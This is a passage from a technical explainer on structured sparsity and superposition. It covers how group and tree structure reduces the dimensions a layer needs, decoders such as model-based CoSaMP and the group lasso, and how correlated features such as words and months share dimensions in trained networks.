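For example, suppose 20 of 10,000 features are active. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible supports, so specifying one takes about 205 bits. If the features instead come in 2,500 groups of four and five groups are active, specifying the support takes only about 50 bits. Both cases have 20 active values, and with δ = ½ the theorem adds log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, for each. These 92 bits are needed even when the support is already known. The totals are about 296 and 141 bits, so grouping reduces the bits for the support by a factor of four but the required m by only about two.

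These totals are useful for comparing structures but not for predicting the size of a real layer. For Gaussian matrices, we can replace the unknown constant with explicit ones from *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, a 2009 paper discussed below. Covering all differences between allowed vectors then takes about 12,100 dimensions without structure and 5,800 with groups, given a tolerance of ½ on lengths and a 1% chance of failure. The first figure is useless as a guarantee because it exceeds the number of features. The proof is loose partly because it adds up failure probabilities without accounting for the overlap between supports.

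### Trees

In hierarchical sparsity, a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "spaniel" requires "dog", and "dog" requires "animal". An allowed support is therefore a connected piece of the tree that includes the root. If every feature has two children, only five such supports have three active features. One is the root with both its children, and the other four are chains made up of the root, one child and one grandchild.

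In general, a binary tree has at most (1/(k + 1)) times "2k choose k" such supports, which is less than 4ᵏ. Naming a support therefore takes less than 2 bits per active feature, however large the tree is. Identifying the support and recovering its values each take a number of measurements proportional to k, so m of order k is enough. Baraniuk and colleagues checked this by simulation, using piecewise smooth signals whose wavelet coefficients form a binary tree. Each time the signal's length doubled, an ordinary decoder needed about k more measurements, while a decoder that used the tree needed the same number as before.

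The saving depends on how many children each feature has. If each parent has b children, specifying the active features means choosing among those children, which takes about log₂(eb) bits per feature. The table shows this for 20 active features out of about 10,000, again with δ = ½.

| Structure | Bits to name the support | Bits for the values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 92 | 296 |
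| One root, all other features its children | 196 | 92 | 287 |
| Tree with 100 children per parent | at most 147 | 92 | at most 239 |
| Five active groups of four | 50 | 92 | 141 |
| Binary tree | at most 33 | 92 | at most 124 |

A broad, shallow hierarchy therefore saves few dimensions. Knowing that an animal is present doesn't help much if a thousand kinds of animal are equally likely.

### When grouping saves nothing

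The comparison between 205 and 50 bits holds the number of active features fixed. In a network, we are more likely to know how often each feature fires. If we hold those rates fixed instead, grouping makes inputs with many active features more common, and the layer has to handle those inputs too.

In the earlier example, 1,000 features are each active on 1% of inputs. If they fire independently, allowing for 18 active features covers 99% of inputs. Identifying the 18 features takes about 127 bits and their values take 83, for a total of 209 after rounding. If the features fire in 100 groups of ten, covering 99% of inputs means allowing for four active groups, or 40 features. Identifying the groups takes only 22 bits, but the values take 183, for a total of 205. Grouping reduces the total by only about four bits, and with a stricter δ it would increase the total, because each value would take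 more bits.

When features are strongly structured, this count mainly limits how many can be active at once and is unlikely to give a useful upper limit on how many a layer can hold. With k = 20, the 205 bits needed to specify 20 separate features out of 10,000 could instead specify five groups out of more than 5 trillion. For binary trees, the bound doesn't depend on the total number of features.

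### Coding complexity

Real features seldom follow strict rules. Fur and ears usually appear together, but a photograph may cut off the ears. A plain count of supports weights a combination that occurs once in a million inputs the same as one that occurs constantly.

Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, replace the count with a code length. They assign each support a length in bits, and the sum of 2^(−length) over all supports must be at most 1. This is the condition for an unambiguous binary code to exist, and it means the supports cannot all have short codes. It is sensible to give the shorter codes to likely supports, and a length of −log₂ p for a support with probability p does this while satisfying the condition.

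The *coding complexity* of a support is its code length plus its number of active features. If all S supports have equal length, this is log₂ S + k, which has the same two parts as before. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any t > 0, a Gaussian W preserves the length of every vector with coding complexity at most B, to within a factor of 1 ± δ, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ if

m ≥ (8/δ²) · (ln 3 + t + B ln(1 + 8/δ)).

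The proof again counts points to check. A support with a long code can stay within the limit B only if it has few active features, so it contributes few points. The restriction on code lengths ensures that the total over all supports within the limit is at most (1 + 8/δ)ᴮ, however many such supports there are.

Suppose that in the example with 2,500 groups, five whole groups are active on 99% of inputs, but any 20 features can be active on the other 1%. The plain count then includes every support of size 20, so the number of bits needed to name a support rises back to 205. A code can instead use about 50 bits for each grouped support and 211 for each of the others. With B = 70, the guarantee covers 99% of inputs but not the remaining 1%, and the requirement is almost the same as it would be without the exceptions.

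Codes can also describe groups that are often incomplete. If each member of an active group is missing 10% of the time, independently of the others, specifying which ones are missing adds about 0.47 bits per member. The average number of bits needed to name the active features rises from 50 to 59, for an average of 18 active features. Naming 18 features with no structure would take about 187 bits. A decoder can instead treat the whole group as active and give the missing members a value of zero, which saves naming bits but adds values. Huang and colleagues define the complexity of a vector as the lowest complexity of any support that contains its nonzero entries, so their theorem uses whichever description has lower complexity.

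Their examples include codes that mix whole groups with individual features, so that a feature can also fire without its group. Another code places features on a graph and uses few bits to name a neighbour of a feature already in the support. In an image where each pixel is linked to the four around it, a connected region takes about 5 bits per pixel, plus the bits needed to name one starting pixel. A graph linking features that often fire together would give a similar saving without requiring fixed groups.

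Unequal firing rates reduce the average number of bits needed to name an active feature, even when features fire independently. With a million features, naming one takes about 13.4 bits on average if firing rates are inversely proportional to rank, compared with 19.9 if all features are equally common.

The most general code takes its lengths from a probability model of the whole support. The average code length is then at least the entropy of the supports, which measures how unpredictable the set of active features is. One can estimate this entropy by fitting a probability model to some observed supports and computing the average code length on others. Apart from sampling error, a poor model can only overestimate the entropy. The supports would usually come from a sparse autoencoder, so any mistakes in its latents would affect the estimate.

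Huang and colleagues summarize the rate for groups as (k/J) log(d/J), which counts only the dimensions needed to identify the active groups. Their theorem also includes the number of active features, so the full rate has an additional term of order k.

### What the count assumes about the decoder and the directions

The savings require a decoder that uses information about which supports are allowed or likely. Blumensath notes that finding the allowed vector that best explains h is difficult for most unions of subspaces, and the practical methods need an efficient way to find the allowed vector nearest to a given one. Basis pursuit does not use information about groups or trees. When W is random with interchangeable columns, the chance that basis pursuit recovers a particular vector does not depend on which features are active, so it gains nothing from structure for a typical support. Zhang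 and Liu (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity*.

A decoder that makes a wrong assumption about which features occur together makes errors even without noise, and extra dimensions do not correct the assumption. Baraniuk and colleagues show that these errors stay small if f is close to an allowed vector. If f is far from every allowed vector, their guarantee again needs m of order k log(d/k), and it bounds the error only by a multiple of the distance from f to its best structured approximation.

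The theorem also assumes a randomly drawn W. It proves that suitable directions exist and that most random choices are suitable, but not that training finds them. Learned directions can violate the property at any m, for example if two features in the same group have directions with inner product 0.9. Even if these two features never fire together, noise can more easily make the decoder confuse them, because switching from one to the other at value 1 moves h a distance of only 0.45, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions.

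Finally, later layers of a network may read features with a single linear readout, in which case structure reduces the number of dimensions needed by less. Even if only one support is allowed, so that no dimensions are needed to identify it, the worst-case interference between random directions still grows like k/√m, and m must still be of order k². A network could avoid this interference by making the directions within a group exactly perpendicular, since random directions in a layer of limited size are only approximately perpendicular.

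## Recovering the values when groups or trees are known

When features form groups or trees, a layer can need fewer dimensions, but only if the decoder uses this structure. If we know the structure in advance, we can build such a decoder by changing one operation in an ordinary decoder.

### Model-based CoSaMP

Needell and Tropp introduced the ordinary decoder in *CoSaMP* (2008). It alternates between guessing the support and fitting the values. Needell (2009), in *Topics in Compressed Sensing*, gives it as a short program, which starts with an estimate f̂ of zero and an unexplained part r equal to h, then repeats these steps:

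1. Compute e = Wᵀr, the inner product of every feature direction with r.
2. Select the 2k features with the largest entries of e in absolute value.
3. Add the features that are already in f̂, which gives at most 3k candidates.
4. Fit the candidates' values to h by least squares, and call the result b.
5. Keep the k largest entries of b in absolute value as the new f̂, and set the rest to zero.
6. Set r = h − Wf̂.

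Baraniuk and colleagues change only steps 2 and 5. The original step 5 keeps the k largest entries of b, which gives the closest vector to b with k nonzero entries. Their model-based version instead projects b, which means taking the closest vector to b with an allowed support. Their step 2 projects e in the same way, but onto sums of two vectors with allowed supports.

For groups, projection ranks each group by the Euclidean length of its values, then keeps the top 2K groups in step 2 and the top K in step 5. A group with values (2, 2, 2, 2) has length 4, so it ranks above a group with values (3, 0, 0, 0), even though 3 is the largest single value.

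Trees need more care, because a large value may lie below a small one. Suppose the root has value 3, its two children have values 2 and 0.1, and the 0.1 child has a child with value 5. If three features are allowed, taking the largest available child at each step selects 2 and misses 5, but the best choice is 3, 0.1 and 5. Baraniuk and colleagues use an algorithm that compares averages over connected pieces of the tree. The piece containing 0.1 and 5 has an average of 2.55, which is more than 2.

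Let n be the noise in h. If W has a model-based restricted isometry constant of at most 0.1 for sums of four allowed vectors, the error after i rounds is at most

2⁻ⁱ‖f‖ + 15‖n‖.

Ordinary CoSaMP has the same guarantee but requires W to satisfy the condition for every sparse support. The proof shows that, ignoring noise, each round at least halves the error. The part of f outside the candidate set has length at most 0.2223 times the previous error. Least squares multiplies this by at most 1.112, and projection at most doubles the result because f is itself allowed, so the closest allowed vector to b is no farther from b than f is. If the assumed structure is wrong, f may not be allowed, and the argument for the projection bound then fails.

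### How much the structure helps in simulations

Baraniuk and colleagues tested the tree version on HeaviSine, a standard piecewise smooth test signal with 1,024 entries, using 80 random measurements. They tested the group version on a signal with 4,096 entries and six active groups of 64, and on a signal with 1,024 entries whose group norms decay gradually. The table gives their reported errors relative to the norm of the true signal.

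| Signal | Measurements | CoSaMP | Basis pursuit | Model-based CoSaMP | Best structured approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeaviSine (tree) | 80 | 1.123 | 0.751 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Six active groups | 960 | 0.723 | not reported | 0.015 | 0 |
| Decaying groups | 200 | 0.711 | not reported | 0.195 | 0.116 |

On HeaviSine, ordinary CoSaMP had an error above 1, which is worse than estimating zero everywhere. The tree version did almost as well as the best tree-shaped approximation with 26 nonzero coefficients. Using the tree structure in iterative hard thresholding, a simpler decoder, lowered its error from 0.627 to 0.080.

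These are single examples, chosen where ordinary decoders have too few measurements, and the advantage shrinks as m grows. In averages over 500 random piecewise cubic signals, the tree version was nearly perfect at m = 3k, while ordinary CoSaMP needed 5k to match it, so using the tree reduced the measurements needed by about 40%. In the group simulations, ordinary CoSaMP needed at least 5k measurements to match the group version. All of these experiments used random measurements and the correct type of structure, so they don't show how the decoders would perform with a trained network's directions.

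### The group lasso and its threshold

Model-based CoSaMP needs to know how many groups are active. A penalty can instead let the data determine the number. The *lasso* adapts basis pursuit to noisy data by minimizing ½‖h − Wf‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|, which is the same kind of penalty that many sparse autoencoders use. The *group lasso* minimizes

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ Σ ‖f_G‖ (one term for each group G),

where f_G is the vector of values in group G. The penalty uses the length of f_G rather than its square. The length has a sharp corner where the whole group is zero, so the penalty can set entire groups to exactly zero. It has no corner where only some members are zero, so it doesn't favour zeros inside an active group.

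The solution is simplest when the directions are perpendicular. Let z be the vector of inner products between h and the directions in one group. Among all vectors of a given length, the closest to z points the same way as z, so the penalty changes only the length. Minimizing ½(‖z‖ − r)² + λr over lengths r ≥ 0 gives r = ‖z‖ − λ, or zero if that is negative. The result is the *block soft-threshold*:

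f̂_G = max(0, 1 − λ/‖z‖) · z.

The ordinary lasso subtracts λ from the absolute value of each inner product separately, stopping at zero. With two features in the group and λ = 1, the two methods give:

| Inner products z | Lasso | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 0.7) | (1.4, 0) | (1.44, 0.42) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (0.19, 0.19) |
| (2.4, 0.1) | (1.4, 0) | (1.40, 0.06) |

In the first row, z has length 2.5, so the group lasso multiplies both entries by 0.6. The weaker feature stays nonzero because its partner is strong. In the second row, neither feature passes the threshold alone, but together they do. The third row shows the disadvantage of the group lasso, which still gives the absent feature a small nonzero value if the 0.1 is only noise.

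For features that are never negative, we replace negative entries of z with zero before applying the threshold. When directions overlap, a solver alternates between adjusting f to fit h better and applying the threshold to each group.

### Block-coherence and sub-coherence

Bajwa and colleagues' block coherence combines similarity within and between groups. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) measures the two separately. Let the columns of W_G be the J directions of group G. The *block-coherence* μ_B measures similarity between groups as the largest value of ‖W_GᵀW_H‖/J over all pairs of different groups G and H, using the spectral norm. The *sub-coherence* ν measures similarity within groups as the largest absolute inner product between two different directions in the same group.

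Without noise, recovery of any K active groups is certain if

KJ < ½(1/μ_B + J − (J − 1)ν/μ_B).

This covers two decoders. One minimizes the sum of the group lengths ‖f_G‖ over all vectors consistent with h. The other is a group version of orthogonal matching pursuit, which at each step picks the group whose inner products with the unexplained part of h form the longest vector. When J = 1, the condition reduces to the ordinary one, k < ½(1/μ + 1).

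If the directions within each group are perpendicular, ν is zero and the condition has a simple geometric meaning. Let s = Jμ_B. This is the largest inner product between two unit vectors that lie in the spans of different groups. The condition becomes

K < ½(1/s + 1),

which is the ordinary coherence condition with groups in place of features.

An example based on one of Eldar and colleagues' constructions shows the difference. It uses 64 dimensions, with the coordinates divided into 16 sets of four. The four coordinate axes in each set form one group, which gives 16 groups. There are another 16 groups of four directions each. In each of these groups, direction number j has entries of ±¼ on coordinate j of every set and zeros elsewhere. We choose the signs so that these 64 new directions are perpendicular to one another.

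The coherence is ¼, so the ordinary condition requires k < 2.5 and guarantees recovery of only two active features, fewer than the four in a single group. For groups, ν = 0 and μ_B = 1/16, so the condition is 4K < 10, which guarantees recovery of two active groups, or eight features.

The ordinary condition guarantees recovery only when few features are active, for the same reason as with spikes and sine waves. With suitable signs, four axes from four different groups add up to the same h as four of the new directions. Knowing that at most two groups are active rules out both explanations of h.

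The improvement is limited for large layers. For a dictionary made of two sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ordinary condition can guarantee recovery of at most 32 features. With groups of four, the group condition can guarantee recovery of at most 16 groups, or 64 features. Eldar and colleagues also note that dividing random directions into groups generally doesn't improve the guarantee much. The improvement can be larger in practice. In their simulations with random directions, the group version of orthogonal matching pursuit clearly outperformed the ordinary version.

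### Similar directions inside a group

Similar directions within a group increase ν, which makes the recovery condition stricter. But identifying the active groups doesn't require separating their members, so we can switch to perpendicular coordinates within each group, as we did with the sum and difference of a pair. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, write W_G = A_G T_G, where the columns of A_G are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as W_G, and T_G is invertible. The new values c_G = T_G f_G are all zero exactly when f_G is zero, so the same groups are active. The dictionary made up of the A_G has zero sub-coherence, however similar the original directions were.

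In the earlier example of 5,000 pairs, the two features in each pair have an inner product of 0.9. Ordinary coherence is therefore at least 0.9, so the ordinary condition guarantees recovery of at most one active feature. If s is at most 0.05 for the planes that the pairs span, the group condition guarantees recovery of up to ten active pairs, or 20 features.

Converting c_G back into separate feature values amplifies noise, as it did for pairs, and larger groups have more combinations of values in which this happens. If every pair among J directions has inner product 0.9, their matrix of inner products has one eigenvalue of 1 + 0.9(J − 1) and J − 1 eigenvalues of 0.1. In a group of ten, the nine independent combinations that distinguish the members therefore have ten times the noise variance they would have with perpendicular directions.

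The choice of coordinates also affects the group lasso. Suppose the only active group is a pair of features with inner product 0.9 and true values (1, 0), with no noise and λ = 0.1. The group lasso in the original coordinates returns about (0.68, 0.26), because moving some of the value to the absent feature changes h very little and a more even split reduces ‖f_G‖. Penalizing ‖c_G‖, the length of the group's contribution to h, gives (0.9, 0) instead. The perpendicular coordinates therefore remove this bias towards an even split, though noise can still produce a wrong split.

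### Penalties for trees and overlapping groups

The group lasso can also represent a hierarchy if the groups overlap. For each feature, we form a group that contains the feature and all its descendants. Setting the "dog" group to zero also sets "spaniel" to zero, but "spaniel" can be zero while "dog" stays active. Zhao, Rocha and Yu proposed such penalties, called composite absolute penalties. Huang and colleagues noted in 2009 that these penalties can handle overlapping groups, but that there was no theory of how well they worked.

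*Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2011) showed that when the directions are perpendicular, applying the block soft-threshold to each group once, from the bottom of the tree to the top, gives the exact solution. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the inner products are 0.4 for "dog" and 1.5 for "spaniel". The ordinary lasso returns 0 and 1, so "spaniel" is active without "dog". The tree penalty first reduces "spaniel" to 1. It then shrinks the pair (0.4, 1), which has length 1.08, to about (0.21, 0.54), so both features stay active.

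This penalty doesn't always enforce the hierarchy. If the inner product for "dog" is negative and values cannot be negative, "dog" becomes zero but "spaniel" can stay active. Projection onto allowed trees would prevent this. The penalty also shrinks deep features more, because a feature three levels down belongs to three groups, so the solver shrinks it three times.

Overlapping groups cause another problem when they don't form a tree. Suppose "spaniel" belongs to a group for dogs and a group for hunting. Setting either group to zero removes "spaniel", so the feature can be active only if both groups are. If one active group should be enough, we can give each group its own copy of the feature and add the copies' values to get the feature's value.

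### When the group lasso beats the lasso

Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, show that the group lasso helps when a few groups cover the active features without including many inactive ones. Suppose k features are active, and K groups containing q features in total cover them. A vector is *strongly group-sparse* if K and q are both small. For noise of variance σ² and a suitably well-conditioned W, the squared errors are at most of order

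- σ²(q + K log(N/η)) for the group lasso
- σ²k log(d/η) for the lasso,

where N is the number of groups and η is the probability of failure. The lasso has to distinguish each active feature from noise in d features, which costs a logarithm per feature. The group lasso pays a logarithm only once per active group, but it also has to estimate a value for every member, including the inactive ones.

Suppose 10,000 features are split into 2,500 groups of four, five groups are active, and η = 0.01. If we ignore σ² and the unknown constants, the group lasso bound is about 82, regardless of how many features in each active group are active. The lasso bound is about 276 if all four are active, 138 if two are, and 69 if only one is. Grouping therefore helps even when half the features in each active group are inactive, but probably not when only one is active. The unknown constants could change how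 many active features per group are needed for grouping to help.

Huang and Zhang's simulations show both outcomes. They used 512 features, of which 64 were active, and 192 random measurements with a little noise. In one example with correct groups of four, the group lasso had a relative error of 0.042, compared with 0.344 for the lasso. In another, the groups had 16 features each, and only a quarter of the features in each active group were active. The group lasso's error rose to 0.669, while the lasso's was 0.362. Averages over 100 runs showed the same pattern. A grouping can therefore make recovery worse just by being too coarse, even if every active feature belongs to an active group.

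Uneven group sizes cause a separate problem. Huang and Zhang tested 32 large groups and 32 single-feature groups, with four groups active at a time. The group lasso beat the lasso when all four active groups were large, and by less when two were large and two were single features. It lost when all four were single features. They attribute this to the penalty being effectively weaker for large groups. They also argue that adjusting the penalty for each group fails in theory and would require tuning too many parameters to be practical. Features that usually fire alone are therefore at a disadvantage if the dictionary also contains large groups.

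When only some features in a group are active, we can add an ordinary lasso penalty on each feature. This is a two-level version of the tree penalty, with whole groups above individual features. In the earlier example with inner products (2.4, 0.1), an individual threshold of 0.2 first gives (2.2, 0), and a group threshold of 0.8 then gives (1.4, 0), so the absent feature is now exactly zero. However, if the individual penalty is too strong, it also removes weak features that are active, and the method loses the main advantage of grouping.

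### Signs of a wrong grouping

The most direct check is to recover f from most of the coordinates of h, use Wf̂ to predict the held-out coordinates, and compare the error with an ordinary decoder's. Huang and Zhang use a similar method, five-fold cross-validation, to choose λ. We should tune λ separately for each decoder, because a poorly chosen λ could make a good grouping look bad.

We should also try shuffled groups, keeping the group sizes the same and, as in the flip test, swapping only features with similar firing rates. If the original grouping predicts no better than the shuffled ones, it probably isn't helping the decoder. It is best to switch to perpendicular coordinates within each group before this test, because otherwise shuffling also changes how similar the directions in a group are, which could change the error by itself.

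If most members of the selected groups have recovered values near zero, the groups are probably too large. We should count only values above the noise level, because the group lasso tends to give absent members small nonzero values. In a tree, if the decoder often includes a parent with a value near zero only because its child was selected, either the hierarchy or the parent's direction is wrong.

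If groups are too small, or split features that fire together, the decoder needs more groups than expected, and the unexplained part of h keeps pointing towards features in groups it left out. Suppose 20 features with equal values are active, each in a different group, but the decoder allows only five groups. Even if it recovers five of the features perfectly, it misses the other 15, so its relative error is at least √(15/20), or about 0.87. Allowing more groups would lower this error.

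These checks can reveal a grouping that predicts h badly, but they can't reveal an incorrect split between similar members of a group, because such a split barely changes h.

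## Working out how correlated features share a layer

The decoders described so far take the feature directions as given, but a network has to learn them, usually by reducing an average error over training data. When features are correlated, a set of directions can have a low average error and still make some features impossible to tell apart.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a one-dimensional layer has to store two features with variance 1 and positive correlation r. The best linear code is h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. If the features have equal means, the best linear readout estimates each as their average, (f₁ + f₂)/2. Each estimate is off by half the difference between the features, and f₁ − f₂ has variance 2(1 − r). The expected total squared error is therefore 1 − r, out of a total variance of 2.

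When two features have correlation r = 0.9, one dimension explains 95% of their variance, but the code stores only their sum. If only one feature fires, with value 1, the readout returns (0.5, 0.5) whichever feature it was. A better decoder wouldn't help, because h is the same in both cases.

These cases are rare enough to have little effect on the average. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on 10% of inputs, a correlation of 0.9 means that one fires without the other on only 1.8% of inputs.

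Two nonnegative features that never fire together can share one dimension without error, because the opposite-direction code from earlier, h = f₁ − f₂ with a ReLU readout, makes mistakes only when both are active. This relationship is hard to see from a correlation coefficient, which is only about −0.11 for 0/1 features that are each active on 10% of inputs and never together.

The table shows how much of each feature's variance the two codes explain, again for 0/1 features active on 10% of inputs.

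| Relation between the features | Same direction, averaging readout | Opposite directions, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9 | 95% | −1% |
| Independent | 50% | 89% |
| Never active together | 44% | 100% |

A negative figure means the readout does worse than always guessing the feature's mean. When one feature fires alone, the opposite-direction code is exactly right in every row, while the same-direction code returns (0.5, 0.5). At a correlation of 0.9, the opposite-direction code is still much worse on average, even though it can distinguish the features.

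### Correlated and anticorrelated sets in toy models

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2022 with small networks that reconstruct f as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where b is a learned vector of offsets. They compared correlated sets, whose features always fire together, with anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature fires at a time.

When the layer had enough room, training gave correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room, it placed them close together, so they interfered positively. With less room still, it merged two correlated features a and b into a single direction for (a + b)/√2 and discarded their difference. (Narrow sparse autoencoders also mix the directions of correlated features, an error called hedging.) Anticorrelated features tended to interfere negatively, as they do in the opposite-direction code.

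Suppose both features of a correlated pair are active, with independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Representing them in perpendicular directions leaves no error but uses two dimensions. In one dimension, merging them leaves an average squared error of 1/12, while representing them in opposite directions with a ReLU leaves 1/3. The squares of the two values add up to 2/3 on average, so merging loses only an eighth of the total squared value, even though the values are independent.

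The arrangement also depends on how often features fire. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, the directions in each pair gradually merged. For dense features, the result matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. They concluded that greater correlation favours PCA and greater sparsity favours superposition.

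In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the feature directions within each set were almost perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. If real networks behave this way, an analyst could study one kind of input at a time and treat the features active on it as if they didn't overlap. PCA might then be a reasonable way to find them.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that correlations also affect how much the arrangement varies between training runs. They trained classifiers to represent seven classes in two dimensions. With independent inputs, the directions differed widely from run to run. When the inputs for two classes fired in pairs, the directions of those classes were perpendicular, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. When activity followed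 a cycle, so that neighbouring classes often fired together, different runs produced nearly identical arrangements. Differences in geometry between two runs may therefore mean that the data does not determine the geometry.

### When interference helps

These toy models mostly overlap correlated features only when a better arrangement isn't available. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can be much more useful with realistic data. In Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs, every principal component carries significant variance, so dropping any of them loses a lot of information. But in real text, the use of thousands of words varies with a much smaller number of topics.

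Prieto and colleagues use the same type of network, in which the directions no longer need to have length one. It reconstructs feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. In the standard account of superposition, ‖wᵢ‖² is close to 1, so the signal is enough to reconstruct the feature. A negative offset and the ReLU then remove the interference.

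To see how interference can help, we leave out the ReLU and measure each feature from its mean. The best linear network makes WᵀW the projection onto the top m principal components of the features. If the features vary in at most m independent ways, meaning that their covariance matrix has rank at most m, the projection reconstructs them exactly. The interference on feature i must then equal

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ,

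which is precisely the part that the signal leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*. The smallest example is two features with correlation 1 in one dimension. Each direction has length 1/√2, so half of the reconstruction of f₁ comes from f₁ and the other half from f₂.

If the rank is higher than m, the average reconstruction error equals the variance in the discarded components. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least d − m of the d units of variance unexplained. With 10,000 such features, 800 dimensions could explain at most 8% of the variance, but they can explain more if the features are correlated.

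Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. A network that recovers each of d features from its own signal needs directions of length near 1, so its squared weights add up to about d. In a projection onto m dimensions, which relies on constructive interference, they add up to m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference. But weight size alone doesn't determine which solution training will reach, because the two can also differ in reconstruction error.

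The two mechanisms can work together. A text about Christmas may contain many related words without containing "Christmas" itself. Constructive interference from these words then produces a false reading for "Christmas", which the ReLU and a negative offset can remove.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 synthetic features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as PCA does. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to pairs of opposite directions. Six dimensions are just enough for each of the six pairs to have its own. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

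### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues built a setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition to study natural correlations between known features. Each feature stands for one of the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each sample combines 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in the sample and 0 otherwise. The dataset has about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples.

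They distinguish two ways of storing overlapping features. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it to within a chosen tolerance. It is in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. They measure recovery by R², the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains.

The months are in linear superposition. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. The directions form a circle in calendar order, which matches the data, where "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so "December" raises the value read out for "Christmas". A text that mentions all twelve months hardly changes that value, because their contributions nearly cancel.

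In a network with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition. That makes 4,595 words, or about 5.7 per dimension. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell below the threshold. Since 522 is less than 800, the total exceeds the number of dimensions only because it includes words that need a nonlinear decoder.

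A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two independent 0/1 features are stored in opposite directions in one dimension, the best linear readout of each has an R² of exactly 0.5. Both features would just pass, even though an increase in one has the same effect on a linear readout as a decrease in the other.

How well the network reconstructs some words depends heavily on their context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary validation text, but the network hardly reconstructed them when each was the only active feature. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Context also helped in 81% of the samples containing "Christmas", which had a reconstructed value of only 0.2 on its own. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every sample.

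The readings of such features depend partly on whether related words appear nearby. If a text mentions the Beatles in an unusual context, the network may fail to detect the mention. An average over ordinary text hides this problem, because most mentions of the Beatles occur near related words.

### Width, weight decay and context

With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but clear clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights.

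Different groups of words lost their structure at different widths. As the network widened, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues attribute this difference to word frequency, because training gives common words more room. A single layer can therefore represent some groups with almost independent directions and others with heavily shared ones.

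Clusters also appeared among words with an R² below 0.3. The network had placed these words near related ones without storing enough information to recover them individually. A feature's position near related features is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents it accurately.

Longer text samples had more active words on average, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. Counts of the dimensions needed for structured supports instead rise with each additional active feature, because they allow every active value to vary independently. But in long samples, much of the additional activity follows from topics already present.

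Weight decay can also reduce the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384-dimensional embeddings to recognize ten classes. As they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. Using the nominal width as m could therefore greatly overestimate the number of dimensions available to features. But counting components can underestimate it, because a rare feature may contribute very little variance.

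Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles when they used a second collection of web text, and when they trained a two-layer transformer to predict which words had appeared so far. The transformer's task still rewards storing a bag of words, so this result doesn't show how much constructive interference occurs in ordinary language models. They also note that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and that their analysis should be extended to networks with separate encoder and decoder weights.

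### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Features can form a circle for reasons other than correlation. Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features, which indicate whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which give a quantity such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. A linear classifier can read a presence-coding feature, and a linear function can recover the number from a value-coding one. Presence-coding features form a circle only if correlations and limited room lead the network to arrange them in one. But if a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting them gives a circle regardless of which inputs occur together.

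They tested this on two tasks whose inputs are uncorrelated because each pair appears only once. In the first task, a network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and predicted the compass direction from one to the other. A linear probe trained on some cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. In the second task, a network added two whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Its embeddings contained sines and cosines that formed circles.

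To check whether the networks used these values, Prieto and colleagues removed different parts of the embeddings and measured accuracy.

| Part of the embeddings kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than 10% of the dimensions but supported most of the performance.

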